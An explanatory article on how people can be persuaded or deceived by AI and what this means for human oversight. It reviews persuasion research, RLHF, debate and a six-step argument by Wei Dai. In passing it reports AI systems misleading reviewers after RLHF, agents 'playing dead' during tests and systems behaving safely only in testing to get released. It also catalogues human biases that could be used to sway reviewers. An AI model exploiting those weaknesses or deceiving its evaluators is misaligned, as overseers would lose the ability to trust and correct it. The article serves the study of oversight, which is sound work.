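# Human vulnerability to persuasion and deception by advanced AI systems

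## Persuasion, deception and the human role in overseeing AI

Human vulnerability to persuasion and deception by AI is a topic in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. It covers how an AI system's words can change what people believe or do for reasons other than good evidence, and what this means for the people who check these systems. Philosophers, psychologists and advertisers studied how people are persuaded and deceived long before chatbots existed, but the AI side of the topic is recent. Large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own) now converse with hundreds of millions of people each week. Developers rely on human judgement of the models' output when they train the models, test them and decide what they may do. If something other than the truth can sway that judgement, the checks that depend on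 it are less reliable than they appear.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether or not the message is true. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might explain how the disease usually develops, what the operation involves, and how patients fared with and without it. If the patient agrees because her reasons hold up under his questions, she has used what philosophers call rational persuasion.

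Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits a flaw in it. Even a true statement can manipulate. If one in ten patients dies from an operation, a surgeon can say that 90% survive or that 10% die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear the survival figure. A surgeon who knows this and mentions only survival to get a signature is exploiting a quirk in how people respond to wording. Some philosophers would excuse her because she has to word the risk somehow. The entry replies that a passenger on a packed train can't avoid bumping into people either, but this doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

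Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief. If a surgeon wrongly tells a patient that 99% survive an operation, and he believes her, she has deceived him. If she knows the real figure, she has lied. If she read 99% in an outdated table and believes it, she is sincere, but the patient is just as wrong about his chances. True statements can also deceive. "None of my patients has died this year" leaves a false impression if she has operated only twice this year. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) calls a true statement chosen to mislead a "palter".

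Many philosophers reserve the word "deception" for intentional acts, so they would not say that the surgeon with the outdated table deceived anyone. That restriction is hard to apply to AI systems, because it is unsettled whether a language model has intentions at all. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) instead defines deception by behaviour, as regularly producing false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than accuracy, whether or not the system literally has beliefs and goals. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a reason not to assume intent. A system that learned from human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate best, and its misleading answers would then involve no plan to mislead. Calling a system deceptive in the behavioural sense therefore leaves open whether it meant to deceive, and a claim that it did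 needs separate evidence.

The boundaries between these terms are less clear than one example suggests. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation. Honest mistakes do not fit that scheme, since the surgeon with the old table deceives without exploiting anything. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same conversation. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. Some define it as bypassing reason, some as trickery and some as pressure, and each account misses clear cases. The trickery account, for instance, misses nagging.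 An experiment's figure for how often a model "manipulates" therefore depends partly on which behaviours the experimenters decided to count.

### What counts as a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a condition under which someone else can reliably shift a person's judgement, whether or not the claim in question is true. The patient's response to the survival figure is an example, because the same wording would help persuade him to have a pointless operation as readily as a good one. A technique is a way of communicating that uses a vulnerability, such as quoting survival and leaving out deaths. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency. The patient shows one, because the two figures carry the same information and a consistent chooser would treat them alike.

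Vulnerabilities are not the same as biases, though. A careful reader with three minutes and no access to the source document can easily accept a wrong summary without any flaw in her reasoning, because her situation makes her vulnerable. Changing a person's mind also does not always reveal a vulnerability. A mathematician who accepts a sound proof is vulnerable only if an unsound one would have convinced her too.

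People who argue about vulnerabilities often confuse three questions that require different evidence: whether an effect exists, whether someone can deliberately produce it in a given person, and whether it changes an important decision.

Experiments usually test for an effect by comparing the averages of two groups. A difference shows that the wording or the conversation had an effect, but most people in the group may not have changed at all, so the difference is little help in judging whether a persuader could pick a particular person and persuade her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat these as separate questions. It reports nine studies, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, that tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on questions of public policy, finance and health. The model could change beliefs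 and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed, and the results differed between topics and between countries.

A change in attitude may also leave the decision unchanged. Someone who moves from 40 to 48 on a scale of agreement may well vote as before. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues followed their attitude question with tasks that asked participants to commit to an action and to put up money. In oversight, the decision is often yes or no, so the reviewer's starting point matters. If a clever argument made reviewers ten percentage points less sure that an answer is wrong, one who began at 80% would still reject the answer, but one who began at 55% would accept it.

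### Where human judgement enters oversight

Oversight means people checking and correcting AI systems, with or without the help of other AI systems. A reviewer is a person who judges an AI system's output in training, testing or use. Reviewers' working conditions differ a good deal between these stages.

Human judgment enters training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers collect human ratings of outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict such ratings. Then they adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would call it correct, and what the reward model predicts.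 Training directly optimizes the reward model's prediction. Because the reward model learned from people, it tends to miss what they miss. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the ways raters can introduce systematic errors into training.

In the next stage, testing, people design the tests, read what the model wrote and decide what counts as a failure. The experiments on Gemini 3 Pro belong to this stage, and some of their results went into the model card, the developer's description of the model's abilities and risks. A test can go wrong even when people read the results correctly. Park and colleagues describe AI agents that learned to "play dead" during a test meant to remove the fastest-replicating variants.

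Reviewers also approve actions once a system is in use. This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as changing a company's code. The UK AI Security Institute expects that automated filters will do the first screening and that a person will eventually need to confirm any costly step taken because of a filter's alarm. That person may be looking at unfamiliar code, and it is hard to stay attentive when nearly all the activity is harmless. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent can act faster than a person can review its work.

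Finally, someone decides whether to release the model. This decision draws on the test results, so a reviewer's earlier mistake can affect it. Park and colleagues warn that a system might behave safely during testing and so secure its release. More directly, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, include human auditors' judgements among the decisions that a system with the wrong objectives could influence by persuasion.

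Oversight is harder when the system knows more than the reviewer. A person reading a program often cannot tell whether it will run correctly, let alone whether it contains a hidden flaw. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges check the work of more capable systems, usually by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones that people can make reliably. The simplest method is to give the reviewer an AI assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who rated whether sentences were factually correct could consult an assistant that supplied search results and quotations from websites. Such help could also make people's judgements worse, especially on items where the assistant is less accurate than the person consulting it.

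Debate is a scalable oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving and Askell give the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without already knowing about passports, and perhaps has to check one fact. Irving and Askell hypothesize that telling the truth is the best way to win, because a capable opponent will expose a falsehood. They warn that this could fail if the judge accepts whatever confirms her views, since she would then reward the debater who exploits those views.

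Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as a single model arguing for one answer and responding to the judge's questions. Debate can also be used in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the judge's verdict as the reward label for a stronger model's answer, so any weakness in the judge would affect what the model learns.

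### Two measures

Studies of persuasion mostly report a percentage-point shift, the change in average agreement on a 0–100 scale compared with a control group. For example, 200 people might rate their agreement with a policy, after which half talk with someone who argues for it and half chat about something unrelated. If the first group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the shift is 8 percentage points. The comparison is needed because people's answers can change between the two ratings for reasons unrelated to the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues used a design of this kind, with a control conversation about a neutral topic. They found that ordinary people recruited online, who typed arguments for a political position, shifted their partners by 4.7 points.

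An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that ten people in a hundred moved by 80 and the rest did not move. These cases would raise different concerns, but the average alone cannot distinguish them. The shift also depends on the control group, so equal shifts in studies with different controls would not mean equal persuasive power. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the shift measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. With a neutral chat as the control, the shift measures the whole effect of a persuasive conversation.

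The false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as right, is a more useful measure of reviewers than ordinary accuracy. (Wen and colleagues call it the false positive rate.) The two can differ greatly because the false-approval rate excludes right outputs. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and two are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is correct 99.8% of the time but has a false-approval rate of 100%. A reviewer who rejects everything has a rate of zero but also rejects every good output, so the rate needs to be read alongside the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects.

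Comparing the rate across two models takes care, because one may have made more obvious mistakes. Wen and colleagues therefore compared a model before and after RLHF only on questions that both versions got wrong.

### Where the views divide

Most participants in this debate agree that people can fall for bad arguments, but one point of disagreement is how many vulnerabilities remain unknown. Psychologists may have tested only the techniques that human persuaders thought of trying, and most of what would work on people may still be undiscovered. Alternatively, people may be harder to persuade than anecdotes suggest, and advertisers, politicians and con artists may have already found most of what works.

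There is also disagreement about whether AI models will discover unknown persuasion tactics. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a model, unlike a printed advertisement, can adjust its approach after each reply in a long conversation. That gives it more chances to find a new tactic. But people's reactions are noisy and differ between individuals, so a tactic that worked once may have worked by luck.

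A third question is whether it helps to catalogue vulnerabilities in advance, with the evidence and known countermeasures for each. Irving and Askell's call for experiments on human judges is an early argument in this direction. But a reviewer who has read about a trick may still fall for it, and the catalogue could also help someone looking for tricks to use. Its value also depends on the answers to the other two questions. If few vulnerabilities remain unknown, a good catalogue could be nearly complete. If many remain and models can find them, the catalogue will always lag behind, and it would make more sense to change procedures so that less depends on any one reviewer's judgement.

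## Biases and tactics known to work on people

Psychologists have proposed far more vulnerabilities than they have confirmed. Over the past fifteen years, researchers who repeated earlier experiments have failed to reproduce many famous findings. The best evidence now comes from multi-laboratory replications, in which many teams run the same experiment with the same materials and report the result whatever it is. Meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies, draw on more data but inherit publication bias, journals' tendency to publish studies that found an effect and leave out those that didn't.

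Both usually report a standardised effect size, often Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If d is zero and one person is picked at random from each group, the person exposed to the influence gives the higher answer half the time. If answers follow a bell curve, that rises to 58% at a d of 0.3, 66% at 0.6 and 92% at 2.

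*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiments behind 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently, one was barely detectable and two did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 findings on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and only 15 produced a significant effect in the original direction. Neither result is an estimate of the share of psychology findings that are true, since the first project deliberately included some effects that researchers already knew to be robust.

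The projects show that robust effects tend to appear in most places and weak ones in few. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues found that the effect being tested predicted the result far better than where the laboratory was or whether participants were online. Olsson-Collentine and co-authors found no significant variation between laboratories in 48 of 68 meta-analyses from thirteen such projects. Most of the societies in the 2014 project were rich and Western, though, so the results are weaker evidence about people in other societies.

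### Judgement under uncertainty

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just considered. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked Berkeley students in 1995 to estimate the length of the Mississippi. The median estimate was 800 miles among students given no number beforehand, 300 among those first asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those first asked the same about 2,000 miles.

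Klein and colleagues repeated four of the 1995 questions but told people something true and nearly useless, for instance that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet or that it is lower than 45,500 feet. In the project's public data, the first group guessed 11,800 feet on average and the second 34,500. The real height is about 29,000. The 22,700-foot gap and the reported effect size (d) of 2.23 imply a standard deviation of roughly 10,000 feet within each group. With an effect that large, someone from the second group would give a higher answer than someone from the first about 94 times in 100. The effect was smaller (d = 1.17) for the distance from San Francisco to New York, which many participants probably had some idea of.

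Measured in feet, the anchoring effect was larger in the original 1995 study, whose two groups estimated Everest's height at 8,000 and 42,550 feet. The original study's d was nevertheless lower, at 0.93, because it was calculated differently, from a correlation averaged over fifteen questions. Comparing standardised effect sizes from studies with different designs requires the same caution as comparing percentage-point shifts from studies with different control groups.

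Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average of 0.825, which remains large after a correction for publication bias. The effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor (the number people see before making an estimate) is visibly random or merely happens to be nearby, and when people have money at stake. In *Many Labs 2*, for example, a number in a phone's model name did not affect estimates of its sales. The effect on prices is less certain. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods and found weaker, less consistent effects in the later studies than in the early ones. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, anchoring was stronger when participants had to keep something else in mind and when the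 anchors were more extreme.

Anchoring may not be a flaw in reasoning. People usually have a reason for mentioning a number, so a listener who knows nothing about Everest might sensibly take 45,500 feet as a hint about its height. This would explain why numbers rolled on dice make poor anchors. Weber and Röseler (2025) regard the mechanism as unsettled. Even if this explanation is right, anchoring is a vulnerability in the sense used here, because listeners would give the same trust to a number chosen to mislead them.

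A surgeon who quotes only the survival rate relies on a framing effect, a change in choice caused by wording alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When they were described as deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die", only 22% did. They argued that people play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses, and that the wording determines whether people see a gain or a loss.

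Klein and colleagues found a d of 0.60 for this problem, about half the original 1.13, with little difference between countries. Researchers disagree about what the effect means. David Mandel (2014) argued that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and found no framing effect when the options said "exactly". Other experimenters have still found a framing effect with unambiguous wording. A simpler change of words has a larger effect. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a d of 1.96 for that contrast.

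Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how common something is. In a problem by Kahneman and Tversky, a taxi hits someone at night in a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports a blue taxi. Out of 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 of the 15 blue taxis as blue and wrongly report 17 of the 85 green ones as blue, so the chance that the taxi was blue is 12 in 29, or 41%. Many people put it at 80%, the witness's accuracy.

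People give base rates too little weight, according to reviews described in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025). Earlier accounts held that people ignore base rates altogether. The paper also reports that people rely on base rates more when they trust the source of the figures. The way the figures are presented matters too. In a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, about 4% of people solved problems of this type when they saw percentages, and about 24% did when they saw counts like those in the previous paragraph.

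Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Peter Wason (1960) told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was "increasing numbers". Most students tested only triples that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and only 6 of 29 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Hart and colleagues' 2009 meta-analysis of 91 studies found that people also prefer to read material that agrees with their views (d = 0.36), though they preferred opposing material when it would help them reach a goal.

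### Repetition, confidence and length

People can also judge a claim by how easy it is to take in. The best-supported example is the illusory truth effect, in which people believe a statement more if they have encountered it before. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe the usual test, which goes back to a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants read a series of statements and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. On average, they rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, whether or not the repeated statements are true.

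In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues put the illusory truth effect at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on the comparison. The literature has grown a lot since then, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. *The illusory truth effect* (Udry and Barber, 2024) concludes that repetition raises belief even in implausible claims and in claims that contradict what the person knows. This doesn't necessarily make people believe the claims outright, since a rating can rise from "certainly false" to "probably false".

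The usual explanation for why repetition makes statements more believable is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports that people read repeated questions faster, as this explanation predicts, and that the effects of repetition shrank as the gap between exposure and test grew. Attention to accuracy matters more. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated advertising claims did not become more credible when people focused on accuracy, regardless of how much advertising surrounded the claims.

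Other supposed cues to truth have less evidence behind them. Some psychologists had reported that concretely worded statements feel truer than abstract ones, but Henderson ran two experiments on this for a thesis and found no effect large enough to matter.

A confident tone can also raise trust, at least until the speaker turns out to be wrong. Price and Stone (2004) had people compare two financial advisers who predicted whether shares would rise. Most preferred the one who gave more extreme probabilities, and thought that adviser more knowledgeable, although the extreme judgements were overconfident. In a study by Tenney and colleagues (2007), mock jurors initially found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one, but found the hesitant witness more credible once they learned that both had made a mistake. Listeners who have no means of checking what a speaker says may never discover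 such mistakes, so they can go on trusting the confident speaker more.

Length also persuades people when they have little reason to read closely. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Some students believed the exam might apply to them, and others believed it would start years after they had left. Students with nothing at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were weak. Students who might have to sit the exam found the proposal less convincing after nine weak arguments than after three. Language models can easily produce extra text, and users have expressed more confidence in longer AI explanations even when the added length did not make the answers more accurate. People also often rate an explanation as better when it contains an unfamiliar technical term, even a made-up one.

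### Social influence

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who studied salespeople and fundraisers, grouped their methods under six principles in his book *Influence* (1984): reciprocity, commitment, social proof (consensus), authority, liking and scarcity. This is still the standard list in marketing, but the evidence is stronger for some principles than for others.

The influence of group consensus has the strongest experimental record. In the 1950s Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others matched it. People answering alone almost never got it wrong. But each participant sat in a group of actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud. On those trials, participants went along with the group about 37% of the time, though around a quarter of them never conformed. Conformity dropped sharply when one actor gave the right answer or when participants could write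 their answers privately, so many of those who conformed evidently hadn't changed their minds about the line. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when people were paid for correct answers.

A message can invoke a consensus without any group being present. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a chapter on manipulative website design, describes a trial with 100,000 late British taxpayers. One letter told recipients that nine in ten people pay on time and that they were in the very small minority who hadn't. It outperformed a plain "nine out of ten people" letter by 3.8 percentage points, a real but small effect on actual payments. The message was also true, so a taxpayer who responded to it wasn't necessarily making an error.

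Stanley Milgram's experiments are the classic demonstration of authority's influence. In 1963 he reported that 26 of 40 men had obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give another man what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts. (The victim was an actor and received none.) Jerry Burger (2009) repeated the procedure but, for ethical reasons, stopped at 150 volts, when the victim was demanding to be let out. Seventy per cent of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's version. In Milgram's other variations, obedience fell to about a fifth when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and to a tenth when two other supposed participants refused to go on.

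Milgram's result is stronger evidence about how people act under authority than about what they believe. Perry and colleagues (2020) analyzed a questionnaire Milgram had collected and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. Some of those who obeyed may have trusted that a university would not let anyone come to harm. Researchers have tested separately whether people defer in the same way to a machine's recommendation, a tendency known as automation bias.

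Liking has a smaller effect. Klein and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with the same quotation, attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. People agreed more when it was attributed to Washington (d = 0.32), and the difference was larger in the United States than elsewhere. Some of this difference is arguably reasonable, since who wrote a political sentence is a clue to what it means.

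The usual example of commitment is the foot-in-the-door request, in which someone asks for a small favour first and a large one later. Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked Californian householders to put a big, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had previously accepted a tiny road-safety sign. The proposed explanation was that people who agree to one such request come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. These groups had only about two dozen people each, and later studies found a much smaller effect. When Beaman and colleagues reviewed the literature in 1983, nearly half the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. The sunk cost effect, in which people persist because of what they have already spent, is related to commitment. Klein and colleagues tested it with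 a football match on a freezing day. People were more inclined to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it was free, but the effect was small (d = 0.27).

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people feel an urge to return favours, known as reciprocity. Armin Falk (2007) worked with a charity that sent about 10,000 letters to donors. Recipients were 17% more likely to give if the letter came with a small gift, and 75% more likely with a larger one. People also seem to return concessions. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to accompany young offenders on a trip to the zoo. Only 17% agreed when asked this alone, but 50% agreed after refusing a much bigger request. The advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the basic experiment and also found that people were more likely to agree after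 refusing a bigger request.

Some experiments cited as evidence of reciprocity test something else. Deceptive Design describes a test on over a million visitors to a British government website. The question "If you needed an organ transplant would you have one?" raised the share who registered as organ donors from 2.3% to 3.2%. The officials credited reciprocity, but the visitors hadn't received anything, so an appeal to fairness would explain the result as well.

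The evidence for scarcity is weaker. Deceptive Design cites a 1975 experiment in which 146 students rated biscuits as more desirable when the jar held two than when it held ten, and more desirable still if they had just seen the supply shrink. The students were split across several conditions, so each group was small. Shops are also often honest about low stock, and in those cases hurrying is reasonable.

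### Detecting lies

People are poor at telling from someone's words and manner whether they are lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which 24,483 judges assessed truthful and lying speakers without special equipment or background information. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Police officers and others with relevant experience did no better than students.

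The gap between 61% and 47% comes from a tendency to believe. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) holds that people accept what they hear without considering whether it is false, until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. Levine argues that this is a good policy in ordinary life, because most statements are honest and constant suspicion would be tiring and socially costly. But it also means that accuracy depends on how many of the statements are honest. If h is the honest share, Bond and DePaulo's averages give

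accuracy = 0.61 × h + 0.47 × (1 − h)

so the same judges would be right 60% of the time when nine statements in ten are true, and 48% of the time when nine in ten are lies. Their ability would not have changed at all.

Chris Street argues instead that people with no useful clue rely on what they know about the situation, which leads them to guess "true" because speakers are usually honest. If so, people who expect lies should lean towards disbelief, and in some experiments they do. The two accounts make similar predictions for a trusting listener, but differ on whether the listener considered the possibility of a lie.

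Most of these experiments used brief recordings of strangers who had little to lose, so their results apply least to cases where the judge can investigate. Park and colleagues (2002) asked people to recall a lie they had uncovered. Nearly all had found out later from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. A person who can check a record is therefore in a much better position than the 54% suggests. There is no reason to think readers would be any better at sensing sincerity in text from a language model, which also lacks the cues of a face and voice.

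### Findings that shrank or disappeared

The best-known replication failures concern social priming, the idea that a subtle cue can change people's behaviour without their noticing. Bargh and colleagues (1996) reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed the walk with infrared sensors and found no such effect. The effect did appear when the experimenters expected participants to walk slowly, which suggests that the original experimenters had influenced their result.

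Two of the effects that Klein and colleagues tested were of this type. An earlier study had reported that Americans gave more conservative answers after seeing pictures containing the national flag, with a d of 0.50, but the replication found 0.03. Another had reported that a faint image of dollar bills made people more supportive of the existing social system, with a d of 0.80, but the replication found −0.02. The original researchers had supplied materials in both cases, and no laboratory's result was close to the original estimate. Kahneman had told readers of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that they had no choice but to accept such findings. He later conceded that he had put too much faith in small studies.

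The persuasion techniques that have replicated best are easier to see than covert cues. People can see an anchor, a repeated claim or a unanimous group, even if they don't realise how much it affects them. The failures to replicate the effects of covert cues matter for AI because many people picture such cues when they imagine a machine manipulating them.

The evidence for nudges is disputed. A nudge changes how a choice is presented to steer people without banning any option or changing its price. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data that year, correcting for publication bias, and reduced the estimate to 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, so when journals favour significant results,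 the small studies they publish show unusually large effects. The correction uses this pattern to estimate what the average would be if the missing studies had been published.

The reply to Maier and colleagues is that one average for all nudges means little, because the category includes everything from reminder letters to cafeteria layouts, and some might work well while most do nothing. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided part of the problem by obtaining every trial that two American nudge units had run, published or not. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points. In trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. So the typical nudge probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than the journal average.

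Defaults, the options that apply if a person does nothing, are the most likely exception. Deceptive Design reports a Chilean government study of over 70,000 participants in which switching cookie tracking from on to off by default raised the share who rejected it by 86 percentage points. Such figures can overstate the effect on final outcomes. Recorded consent to organ donation is above 85% in European countries that presume it and below 28% in those that ask people to sign up. But as Richard Thaler pointed out, hospitals still usually ask the family, who can learn little from presumed consent about what the person wanted. Defaults also differ from persuasion because they can work on people who never thought about the question.

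The table gives the best available estimate for each of the main effects.

| Effect | Size | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number that seems relevant | d about 0.8; 1.2 to 2.4 in the 2014 replication | High; weak or absent with random numbers |
| Gain and loss framing | d = 0.60 | High; meaning disputed |
| Base-rate neglect | About 4% solve problems stated in percentages | High; counts help |
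| Preference for agreeable information | d = 0.36 | Fair; reverses when other information is useful |
| Illusory truth | d about 0.4 to 0.5 | High; absent when people focus on accuracy |
| Conformity to a unanimous group | Wrong on 33% of trials | High; one dissenter greatly reduces it |
| Liked source | d = 0.32 | Fair; varies by country |
| Sunk cost | d = 0.27 | Fair |
| Foot-in-the-door | Small on average | Mixed |
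| Lie detection | 54% correct | High for brief recordings of strangers |
| Nudges in general | d = 0.43 before correction, 0.04 after | Disputed; defaults look stronger |
| Flag and money priming | d about 0 | Failed |

### Why the lists have no agreed structure

Davies and Roy-Stang count over 200 biases in the literature, and other lists contain well over a hundred. These totals are not a good guide to how many separate weaknesses people have. Researchers name effects after the experiments that produced them, so one underlying tendency can acquire several names. One name can also refer to different effects. Klein and colleagues report a "norm of reciprocity" effect (d = 0.30) in which people were more willing to let North Korean reporters into their country if they had first said whether North Korea should admit theirs, which has nothing to do with returning favours. Davies and Roy-Stang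 use "availability cascade" as another name for the illusory truth effect, although Kuran and Sunstein introduced the term in 1999 for a social process in which a belief spreads because more and more people express it.

Classifying biases by cause would be more useful, but it requires knowing the causes. Anchoring, for example, has one of the largest bodies of evidence in psychology, yet its mechanism is still disputed. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early, the anchor may bring matching facts to mind, or it may change how large other numbers seem. Each theory would group anchoring with different biases. Davies and Roy-Stang describe schemes that sort biases by the mental shortcut that supposedly produces them, by whether they operate in individuals or groups, and by the psychological need they serve. A bias can fit into all of these schemes at once, so evidence can't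 show which scheme is right.

People also disagree about what counts as correct judgement, and therefore as a bias, as the dispute over anchoring shows. This may not matter much for oversight. Researchers could list the conditions under which reviewers accept wrong outputs without deciding whether the reviewers were irrational, and that list would probably be shorter than a list of biases.

### From averages to individuals

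These average effects do not show that someone could steer a particular person. In Klein and colleagues' framing experiment, for example, each participant saw only one version of the problem, so nobody knows which of them would have chosen differently if they had seen the other.

A persuader could first try to find people who are susceptible. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, tested whether this is possible for anchoring. They collected 41 studies, with 9,825 participants, in which each person answered at least two anchoring questions. If some people are generally easy to anchor, those who stay close to the anchor on one question should also do so on the others. The average correlation between questions was only 0.126, below the usual minimum of about 0.3 for a test. By the standard formula, a tester would need around 17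 such questions for acceptable reliability. The few studies with high correlations were mostly flawed because they picked out people who gave high numbers in general.

This result has two possible explanations. A person's susceptibility may vary so much from one question to the next that past behaviour does little to predict it. Or anchoring may affect nearly everyone to about the same degree, which would leave few differences to measure and no need to look for easy targets. Röseler and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The huge effects for Everest fit the second explanation better, but most people had no opinion on those questions to begin with.

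Bond and DePaulo (2008) found a similar pattern in lie detection, where judges' scores differed by about as much as chance would produce. The people they judged differed far more in how honest they seemed, and some seemed honest whether or not they were lying. An organisation that wanted to hire people who are unusually good at spotting lies would therefore struggle to find any.

The choice of scenario also limits what laboratory results can show about real attempts to persuade. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, their commentary on the 2014 project, point out that repeating one scenario in dozens of laboratories gives a precise estimate for that scenario only. The disease problem might produce a larger or smaller effect than framing usually does. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a software change has different knowledge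 and incentives from a student reading about 600 imaginary patients, so researchers would need to test reviewers on that decision.

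## The view that people have many undiscovered vulnerabilities

Nearly every effect that psychologists have confirmed began as someone's guess that a technique might work. Some AI safety researchers suspect that this method has found only a small part of what would work on people. Their main argument compares human judgement with machine learning systems. Researchers have become very good at making these systems fail, even ones that seem reliable.

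### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a programmer who devised an early proposal for digital money, made the argument in a series of online discussions in late 2018. He thought that safety researchers were studying how AI systems fail while assuming that the people in charge of those systems do not. He had two kinds of failure in mind. Under distributional shift, a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. With an adversarial input, someone has searched for an input that makes the system respond wrongly. His argument has six steps:

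1. Machine-learning systems that do well on familiar inputs often fail under distributional shift and on adversarial inputs. (Empirical, and well established.)
2. Evolution and experience shaped human judgement in a narrow range of conditions, and no designer checked how it would work elsewhere. (Empirical, and hardly disputed.)
3. Systems that arise in this way tend to share the failures in step 1, whatever they are made of. (Empirical, but supported mainly by analogy.)
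4. People therefore probably have similar failures. (Follows from steps 1 to 3.)
5. Advanced AI will expose those failures, either by changing the world quickly or by searching for messages that move people. (A forecast.)
6. An AI system that does only what people approve of is therefore not necessarily safe, even if it is trying to help them. (Follows from steps 4 and 5.)

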